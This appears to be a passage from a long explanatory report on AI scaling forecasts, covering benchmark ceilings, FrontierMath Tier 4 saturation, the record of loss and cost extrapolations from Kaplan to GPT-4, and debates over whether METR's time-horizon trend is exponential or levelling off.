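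*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers another reply. On some tasks, its models stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened even when the score gave credit for partial confidence in the right answer, so strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation in those cases.

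In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. A smooth fall in loss on correct answers doesn't determine the probabilities of the wrong options.

The original argument therefore explains many jumps but not all of them. Its main practical lesson for someone looking for a ceiling is to check a flat score against a finer-grained measure, such as the number of correct steps or the probability of the right answer.

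### The best score for a given amount of compute

The causes of flattening discussed so far come from the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, examines how high scores go for a given amount of pretraining compute and whether that limit moves over time.

The researchers used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They added results from their own tests of about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Many of these were different developers' versions of the same base model, so scores varied widely at equal compute.

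For each test, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that should lie above 98% of the scores at any given compute. They call this a capability boundary. The curve is a sigmoid in log compute, with an asymptote that cannot exceed 100%. The fitting method penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

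The single best score was not used because it depends too much on luck and on how many models people have tried. For example, Benchmaxx, a one-billion-parameter model whose name suggests it was tuned for benchmarks, scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

The following boundaries are for 10^24 operations, a little under twice the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

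| Test | Subject | Boundary | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | rose at first |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% | stable |
| MATH level 5 | hard contest mathematics | 53.9% | kept rising |
| MuSR | reasoning about stories | 53.5% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable |

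To test whether the boundary was stable, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked what share of models from the next exceeded it. If the boundary has not moved, about 2% should exceed it. On the four tests marked stable, the share was within two percentage points of 2%. On MATH level 5, too many newer models exceeded the boundary for it to count as stable. The boundaries from the leaderboard also held for most of the 2,400 additional models, again with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

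This is useful evidence for planning, but it is a weaker test of a ceiling than it may appear. A boundary that is far too high would also pass the two-point criterion, since the share of models above it cannot fall below zero, and the fitting penalty would penalize that mistake only lightly. Taking compute into account reduced the average error in the share of models covered only moderately, from 3.6 percentage points for a flat line that ignored compute to 2.2 for the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues also checked each later period only within the range of compute that the earlier one had covered, so they did not test the asymptotes, which describe models with far more compute.

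Mathematics scores probably kept rising because training after pretraining improved. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH level 5 and IFEval, the two tests whose boundaries moved, so later training had much more to add on those two. Scores could also have risen because models memorised test questions. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared 90 models' log-odds on an older mathematics test and on AIME 2025. Models released after AIME 2025 did slightly better on it than their results on the older test predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

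Zhang and colleagues describe their boundaries as summaries of current practice and expect that a new training method or architecture could raise them. The stable boundaries are therefore limits of what developers achieved over about two years with a given amount of compute.

### How FrontierMath Tier 4 ran out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with research-level problems that can take an expert days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the best model had scored 6.3% and most leading models had scored zero. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported a score of 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported 38%.

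| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | corrected | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | corrected | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% |

The large jump in the middle of the table reflects both better models and a better test. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, so a perfect model might have scored far below 100% on the old version.

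OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so its models could have had an unfair advantage. The earlier results show no sign of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, or 40 of the 41 private problems, so a later model can improve on it by at most one problem. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), AI models had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

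The same model scored far lower on a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026 and requires a computer-checked proof or disproof of each. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Tier 4 scores flattened near the top while mathematics was making some of the fastest progress in its history.

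### When a plateau would indicate a real limit

A plateau at 60% or 70% could more easily reflect a real limit than one at 97%, but the same faults can cause both. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) tried to tell the two causes apart, using the easier Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% at least once, and the gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. Epoch AI then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

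Across all models and runs, AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that this total would stay below 70% even if the same models made more attempts. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models.

Repeated attempts were a good check because they separate problems a model solves unreliably from those it may be unable to solve. Lucky guesses were also unlikely, since most answers were large integers or complicated expressions. But the allowance for errors was much too small. The June 2026 review led Epoch AI to correct or remove 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, and some of the problems that no model could solve were probably impossible to get right as written. Tools also mattered, since ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that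 no other system had.

Stronger evidence that a plateau reflects a limit specific to the task would start with experts confirming that the unsolved questions have answers and that the answer key is correct. Some of those questions should be only slightly harder than the ones the models can solve, so that a gap in difficulty cannot explain the plateau. More attempts, longer reasoning, better tools and a different harness should make little difference to the scores. Models with different sizes, data and training methods should fail on largely the same questions while continuing to improve on other tests. If they stopped improving everywhere, the cause might instead be a general slowdown in development.

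Small models' results on MMLU-Pro meet some of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94% on MATH level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models do better on MMLU-Pro, so many of the questions that small ones miss must be answerable. Small models probably score lower because the test requires a lot of factual knowledge, which they have less room to store. Even this limit has risen, from an estimated 15% for models of the same size at the start of the data.

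## Which extrapolations from scale failed, and which held?

Curves fitted against size, data or compute have mostly given accurate forecasts of the loss of larger models trained in much the same way. Forecasts of maximum performance, cost and scores on single tests have often failed. These errors have four main causes. The measurements may cover too short a range to determine the formula's constants, or the formula may have the wrong shape. Developers may change the training recipe after the fit, or researchers may change the measure, for example by scoring the same test more strictly.

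### Why the advice on model size was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models because, in their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as about C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which gives the loss a final drop. Kaplan's team planned its runs for about 130 billion tokens and took the losses for shorter training from partway through, before this drop, so short training looked less effective than it was. A small compute budget allows only a short run for a large model, so this error would make the best model size look too small. The error matters less with a larger budget, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute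 than it really does.

Porian and colleagues later reproduced both results in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that the schedule was not the decisive factor. They traced the gap to three other choices, two of which were the length of Kaplan's warm-up and his team's decision not to retune the optimiser for each scale. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's standard warm-up took 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, but at 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-million-parameter model should train on only 200 million tokens in total.

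The remaining choice was how to count parameters and compute. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the matching calculation at the model's output. One of their small models had about 0.4 million parameters in its two layers and 6.4 million in its embedding, so they counted only about one seventeenth of its parameters. For their largest model the difference was about 5%. Leaving out the embedding therefore exaggerated how fast model size grew.

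These choices distort results most for small models, and many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann's team also noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at larger compute budgets, which a single power law cannot show.

Chinchilla tested the new advice well outside the fitted range. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at nine fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 operations. Chinchilla used Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23, or 192 times as much. It outperformed Gopher with a quarter as many parameters, but this did not establish the exact optimum, which another of the three methods put at 40 billion parameters instead of Chinchilla's 70 billion. The later refit of the formula changed its constants but supported the same advice.

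### Two curves that could not both be right

The slow growth in data also led to the crossing curves that Kaplan and colleagues offered as a guess at maximal performance. One curve gave the best loss for a compute budget of C petaflop-days:

L = (3.1 × 10^8/C)^0.050

Another gave the lowest loss that any model could reach with D tokens:

L = (5.4 × 10^13/D)^0.095

A compute-efficient run that never repeats text trains on about 4 × 10^10 · C^0.26 tokens. Substituting this number for D gives the lowest loss possible with that much data.

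| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the compute curve predicts a lower loss than the data curve allows, so at least one of the curves must have broken down by that point. The table uses the paper's rounded constants. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing earlier, at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of about 1.7 nats, and warned that small changes in the exponents could move these numbers by a factor of ten either way.

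They suggested that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy per token. But this apparent limit came mostly from giving large models too little text. The position of the crossing depends mainly on how fast data grow with compute, and they had data growing only as C^0.26. If data grow as C^0.5 instead, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the data curve falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the compute curve. With the other constants unchanged, the crossing then moves beyond 10^50 petaflop-days.

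Developers have since passed the conjectured limit. Chinchilla used about 6,700 petaflop-days and 1.4 trillion tokens, 3.5 times as many tokens as Kaplan's formula would have given. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 230,000 petaflop-days, which is 23 times the limit. Loss continued to fall after GPT-4, from about 0.91 to about 0.76 for a later OpenAI model, according to figures Pachocki published in November 2026. The entropy estimate of 1.7 nats is harder to check because it applies to one collection of web pages and one tokeniser. Its closeness to Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 is probably a coincidence.

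### Projected costs that fell by a factor of a billion

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) used 1,058 research papers to estimate how much computing power it takes to reduce errors on well-known benchmarks. It fitted power laws in which the compute required is proportional to (1/error)^α. For ImageNet, which tests whether a model can recognise objects in photographs, α was about 9 or 14, depending on how compute was measured. For MS COCO, which tests whether a model can locate objects in a picture, it was about 50. The extrapolated costs were enormous, and the paper concluded that progress along current lines was becoming unsustainable.

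Two years later, the researchers repeated the analysis with newer models in a revised version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*.

| Target | Projected training cost, 2020 | Projected training cost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | $10^11 | $10^9 |
| ImageNet, 1% error | $10^20 | $10^16 |
| MS COCO, 30% error | $10^15 | $10^6 |
| MS COCO, 10% error | $10^36 | $10^14 |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text), 2% error | $10^35 | $10^22 |
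| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions about a passage), 2% error | $10^7 | $10^12 |

Results from the intervening years allow a more direct check. The best error on MS COCO fell from 46.7% to 38.7%. The 2020 power law implies a cost of several billion dollars for the newer result, but the revised estimate is about $100,000. On ImageNet, the best error fell from 11.5% to 9.0%. The old curve implies a cost of about $30 million for the 9.0% result, compared with about $1 million in the revision. These comparisons are rough because all the published costs are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

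Better methods explain only a small part of the billionfold change in two years. Both versions of the paper estimate that three years of algorithmic improvements are worth a tenfold increase in compute. The change came mainly from uncertainty in the exponent, α. Reducing the error on MS COCO from 46.7% to 30% takes about four billion times more compute if α is 50, but only about 1,200 times more if α is 16, the revised value. The 2020 models covered too narrow a range of errors to determine α well enough for such a long extrapolation.

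The choice of formula mattered just as much. An exponential curve fitted the 2020 data about as well as the power law did, but it implied that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would cost $10^19 instead of $10^11.

The projected cost for SQuAD rose for a different reason. Its best recorded error went up from 4.6% to 9.4% between the two versions, although models had not got worse. The revision counts only exact matches with the reference answer, while the earlier figure probably came from a score that gives partial credit.

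Calling the whole forecast a failure would be unfair, because Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these costs. They argued that deep learning would need much more efficient methods to reach the targets, and no model in the 2022 tables had reached any of those targets. Developers have since made training more efficient and also spent far more on it, so the broader prediction that costs would constrain progress is hard to judge.

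The revision also describes a projection that was too optimistic. The error of NASNet, a family of image models, falls unusually fast as the models get larger. Extending that trend to the compute of one of the largest image models gives an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than any real model had achieved. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the trend is steep mainly because the small versions perform so badly. Shrinking a good model until it barely works produces a steep curve, but a larger version wouldn't necessarily keep improving at the same rate.

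### Tasks that got worse before they got better

Some scaling curves have pointed in the wrong direction. *Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Anyone who extended those trends would have expected even larger models to do worse still.

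In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), Wei and colleagues tested models trained with up to five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance continued to fall on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and improved with scale on the last.

Their explanation is that many of these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In one task, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the examples it sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the test question describes a bad bet that won. A small model cannot follow the task and guesses. A medium-sized one learns to judge by the result and gets the answer wrong, while a large enough one works out the odds. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on this task too.

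A straight line fitted to the small and medium models has the wrong form for a task on which performance falls and then rises with scale. A broken power law could describe the reversal afterwards but could not have predicted it from the falling part of the curve. It is unclear whether performance on the four remaining tasks will reverse.

### Loss predicted from much smaller runs

Predictions of loss have a much better record. Kaplan's loss curve for model size came from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, trained in a similar way, had 175 billion, and its loss was only slightly worse than predicted. The paper's loss predictions held even though it was wrong about the best training recipe, because the curve described what would happen if developers kept training models as Kaplan's team had.

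The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the longest successful extrapolation that a developer has documented in detail. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own code by fitting a power law with a floor, L = aC^b + c, to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to the predicted one.

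An extrapolation that long tests the floor more strictly than most. Two curves discussed earlier, with floors of 1.00 and 1.25, differ by 0.02 at ten times the largest fitted run and by 0.10 at 10,000 times. But OpenAI did not publish the constants or the size of its error, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely the result constrains c.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

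Smaller laboratories can make successful predictions of this kind if they tune their models carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves' predictions on a model of 268 million. Accuracy depended most on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each scale, they found no usable curve. With 64, the curve was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

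Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underestimate how well the small models can perform, while getting the larger ones about right. The fitted curve would then be too steep and would overestimate the gains from scale.

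Lourie and colleagues found that, even with good tuning, the floor varied widely between fits to different samples of runs, although the curves agreed near the data. This affected a comparison of two Transformer designs: pre-norm, which rescales the numbers passing between layers before each block of calculations, and post-norm, which rescales them afterwards. Pre-norm did better at every size they tested. Curves fitted with a separate floor for each design predicted that post-norm would eventually do better, but curves fitted with a shared floor predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. The long-range forecast therefore depended on the floor, the constant that the data determined least well.

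### Predicting test scores

Forecasting test scores takes another step, because the forecaster has to know how scores depend on loss or compute. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) was one of the first detailed attempts. It used the scores of GPT-3's eight sizes on 11 categories of tests, including translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Finnveden fitted straight lines and S-curves to the scores against the logarithm of the loss, then used Kaplan's formulas to convert loss into compute. Finnveden also assumed that progress would follow the slower data curve after Kaplan's curves crossed, which makes the crossing a bend in the trend instead of a limit.

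Finnveden estimated that near-maximal scores would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, and that they were more likely than not with 10^5 to 10^6 times as much. The S-curves ran from 0% to an assumed ceiling of 100%. Finnveden considered them the more sensible median guess but thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, provided a test two years later. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, found that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. It did better than predicted on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, and worse at filling in missing words, working out what pronouns refer to, and answering factual questions. PaLM also used better methods than GPT-3, so Finnveden thought the result was arguably below trend after accounting for them.

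GPT-4's average was also close to the trend, but this was a weaker test. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the relevant benchmarks, the figure for GPT-4's compute was an outside estimate, and Finnveden had by then added PaLM to the fit and replaced Kaplan's formulas with Chinchilla's. GPT-4 scored above 95% on two of the four benchmarks, which left little room to measure improvement in later models on those two.

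Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined models from many developers instead of relying on a single family. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Three weighted combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation among models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. They used these combinations as a measure of capability, S, and proposed that

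S ≈ θ·log C + ν

for a model trained with compute C, where θ and ν are constants for each family. The error on a more complicated task is then a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the components of S.

Within each model family, the first component followed log compute closely, with an R² above 0.9, but the constants differed greatly between families. Ten times the compute raised the component by 0.52 for Llama 2 but by only 0.13 for OPT, an older family, so a forecast based on how OPT scaled with compute would have greatly underestimated Llama 2.

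With this method, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted several supposedly sudden abilities using models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both were back-tests against existing results that the researchers had held back. The method needs a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks as input. It can therefore predict how well a model with a given general ability will do on a particular task, but someone must first predict that general ability for a future model. Its formula lets the error fall to zero, so it assumes a perfect score is possible and provides no estimate of a ceiling.

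Average benchmark scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* estimated each model's loss from its size and data, fitted curves relating benchmark scores to that loss, and tested the curves on larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, the typical error was about 6 percentage points for the average of BIG-Bench Hard, a group of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. If errors on different tasks were independent, averaging 23 tasks would reduce the error from 18 points to about 4, rather than 6, so some of the error is probably shared.

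*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from pretraining loss. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed the usual formula, improving smoothly along a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on the other 28 fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or showed no trend.

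The 39% is the success rate of one family of curves, and some of the other tasks might be predictable with a different formula, such as a sigmoid for a sudden jump. The results also depend on the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three behaved differently. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too small a range of losses, but the trend was clearer in the other, which covered a wider range.

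Even the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to do better than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed, although the models and their test scores were the same.

### The forecasts side by side

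The next table gives the main cause of error where the forecast missed.

| Forecast | Curve and data | Distance extrapolated | Outcome | Cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's loss | power law; up to 1.5 billion parameters | over 100 times the parameters | held, slightly optimistic | |
| Kaplan's best model size | power law; many models under 100 million parameters | to models of 175 to 530 billion parameters | failed; the models were too large for their data | short range, changed recipe |
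| Kaplan's maximal performance | two crossing power laws | several orders of magnitude in compute | passed | changed recipe |
| Chinchilla's best model size | power law; up to 3 × 10^21 operations | 192 times the compute | held | |
| Cost of 30% error on MS COCO | power law; published models | a billion times the compute | estimate fell a billionfold in two years | short range, changed recipe |
| Cost of 2% error on SQuAD | power law; published models | 100 times the compute | the two estimates are not comparable | changed measure |
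| Continued decline on 11 prize tasks | falling trend; the contest's models | 5 times the compute | held on 4 | wrong form |
| PaLM's test scores | S-curves; eight GPT-3 models | 8 times the compute | average held; single categories missed in both directions | wrong form, changed recipe |
| GPT-4's loss | power law with a floor; smaller models | 10,000 times the compute | held | |
| GPT-4's coding scores | power law; smaller models | 1,000 times the compute | held for most problems; too high for the easiest | unknown |
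| GPT-4's agent scores | sigmoid; models weaker than GPT-3.5 | from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | held in a back-test | |
| Loss of a 268-million-parameter model | power law with a floor; 4 to 34 million parameters | 8 times the parameters | held after extensive tuning | |

How far a trend was extrapolated does not by itself explain whether it held. The prediction for GPT-4's loss held over a factor of 10,000 in compute, while the trends on most of the prize tasks failed within a factor of five. The successful loss forecasts all used a smooth measure and a nearly unchanged recipe, as did the ScaleRL forecast for reinforcement learning, which held over a doubling of compute.

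### Do predicted ceilings fail more often than predicted growth?

The table cannot show how often forecasts fail, because people chose which forecasts to publish and discuss. Some of that selection makes failure look more common than it is. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid people to find tasks that broke the usual trend, and an overturned forecast makes a more interesting paper than a routine success. Developers use scaling curves to plan many training runs, but they seldom write about the runs whose loss matches the forecast.

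Companies also have reasons to publish their successes and keep failures private. OpenAI mentioned the group of HumanEval problems on which its forecast was too high, but the graph in its report showed a group on which the forecast was accurate. The audit of 46 tasks is less vulnerable to either bias because it classified every task in an existing collection, but it measured how often a curve fitted, not how often a forecast came true.

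The forecasts of limits discussed here were less accurate than the forecasts of growth. Models passed Kaplan's conjectured maximum, Thompson's cost barriers moved by many orders of magnitude, and most of the declines on the prize tasks stopped or reversed. The growth forecasts for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 were close, although several were slightly too high. The projection for NASNet was probably much too high, but nobody trained the model that would have tested it.

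Claims of a ceiling on AI capability are easier to refute than forecasts of growth. A growth forecast usually concerns the next model, while a ceiling is a claim about every later model, and any one of them can refute it by exceeding the limit. When growth falls short, defenders of the forecast can say that the model needed more data or better tuning, and if nobody trains a larger one, the forecast is never tested.

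Changes of recipe also tend to make forecasts too low, because developers try many changes and keep the ones that help. Later models usually do better than a curve fitted to the old recipe predicts, exceeding predicted ceilings and growth forecasts. PaLM is a partial exception, because its average only matched the trend despite two years of improvements. If useful changes became rare, growth forecasts that depend on them would start to fail, and ceilings fitted to existing recipes would hold for longer. A curve fitted to models of a single recipe would not show that useful changes had become rare.

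## Do trends over time show AI progress levelling off?

The main measures of AI ability have risen at a steady or increasing pace since 2023, so trends over time do not show progress levelling off. A plateau that researchers projected in early 2026 has not appeared. But these data cannot rule out a later slowdown, and some forecasts of ever-faster growth have also been badly wrong.

### What a curve against time mixes together

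A curve that plots capability against release date reflects improvements to the training recipe, which a curve fitted to models trained with a single recipe leaves out. The release-date curve also reflects changes in spending, hardware, data and how much reasoning models do before they answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year developers spend three times as much on training, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute, and better methods make each operation three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 12.6-fold a year. If the length of task that an AI can complete is proportional to effective compute to the power of 0.55, task length doubles about every six months. If spending then stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 4.2-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise to about ten and a half months. The plot of task length against time would bend, even though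 task length would depend on effective compute exactly as before. A new method can also hide a real limit by keeping the line straight as another source of progress runs out.

The floor in Hoffmann's formula applies to one training recipe. Developers change their recipes over time, so an asymptote in a trend over time is a prediction about everything they will ever spend and invent. Past release dates and scores are weak evidence for such a prediction.

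### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend over time comes from the evaluation group METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a human expert would need.

To measure it, METR gives AI agents and software engineers the same tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For each AI, METR then fits

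ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·log2(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success to 57% of their previous value. By this formula, GPT-5 should succeed on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can work on its own, a misreading that one of the measure's main developers corrects in a January 2026 note for METR.

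The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth. In its original study, published in March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

Horizons have since grown faster than the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold a year. The January note gives a similar rate, with horizons growing about sixfold in the nine months after the original study.

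Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its February 2026 progress report it described the expanded set as nearly saturated. The highest horizons therefore depend on a small number of long tasks, and for many of these the human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

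### A rival curve with a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They first fitted a single sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so it had already passed.

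A sigmoid that starts from zero is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here falls in June 2025. METR estimated a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve passes within about five minutes of a typical data point, so its height in June must be around 100 minutes. This implies a ceiling of roughly 3 hours 20 minutes.

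The sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but the comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Predicting twice the true horizon gives an error of about four minutes for GPT-4 but 137 minutes for GPT-5. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, while a logarithmic fit weights both errors equally. The sigmoid also has three constants, one more than the exponential, which gives it more freedom to match the data.

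Their second model treats ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

The term b represents the base model and r represents reasoning. Each is a sigmoid function of release date, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, b has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

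Ge and colleagues multiply the two terms because a series of technologies can then look like one exponential. If k sigmoids rise one after another, each grows roughly as e^x before the first inflection, where x is time, so their product grows roughly as e^(kx). Each sigmoid stops contributing as it levels off, and the product stops growing when the last one has levelled off. On this view, reasoning became the source of growth when base models stalled, and only another breakthrough of similar size could prevent a plateau.

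In this simplified version, the growth rate falls from the first inflection onwards, but actual time horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up only because it adds a bonus for reasoning to some AI models partway through.

The projected plateau also depends on an inflection point several months after the last data point, and measurements from before an S-curve's midpoint constrain its top only weakly. Ge and colleagues tested their fits only on the data used to make them, which they list as a limitation. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and consider continued exponential growth plausible too. A later version for ICML has a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

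### What later models did

The single sigmoid had failed before the paper appeared, because METR had already published an estimate above its implied ceiling. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January, quotes METR's estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models in the fit. That is about 45% above the ceiling. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This is more than three times the ceiling, though estimates this high are very uncertain.

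The two-part model is harder to check because it differs from METR's exponential only after July 2026. METR's original chart ended in May with Claude Mythos, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the growth up to that point as exponential. In November, METR published an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a general plateau after July, although it does not cover every kind of work. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

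The pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models changed little from 2023 to 2025, as expected under the two-part model, but it fell quickly in 2026.

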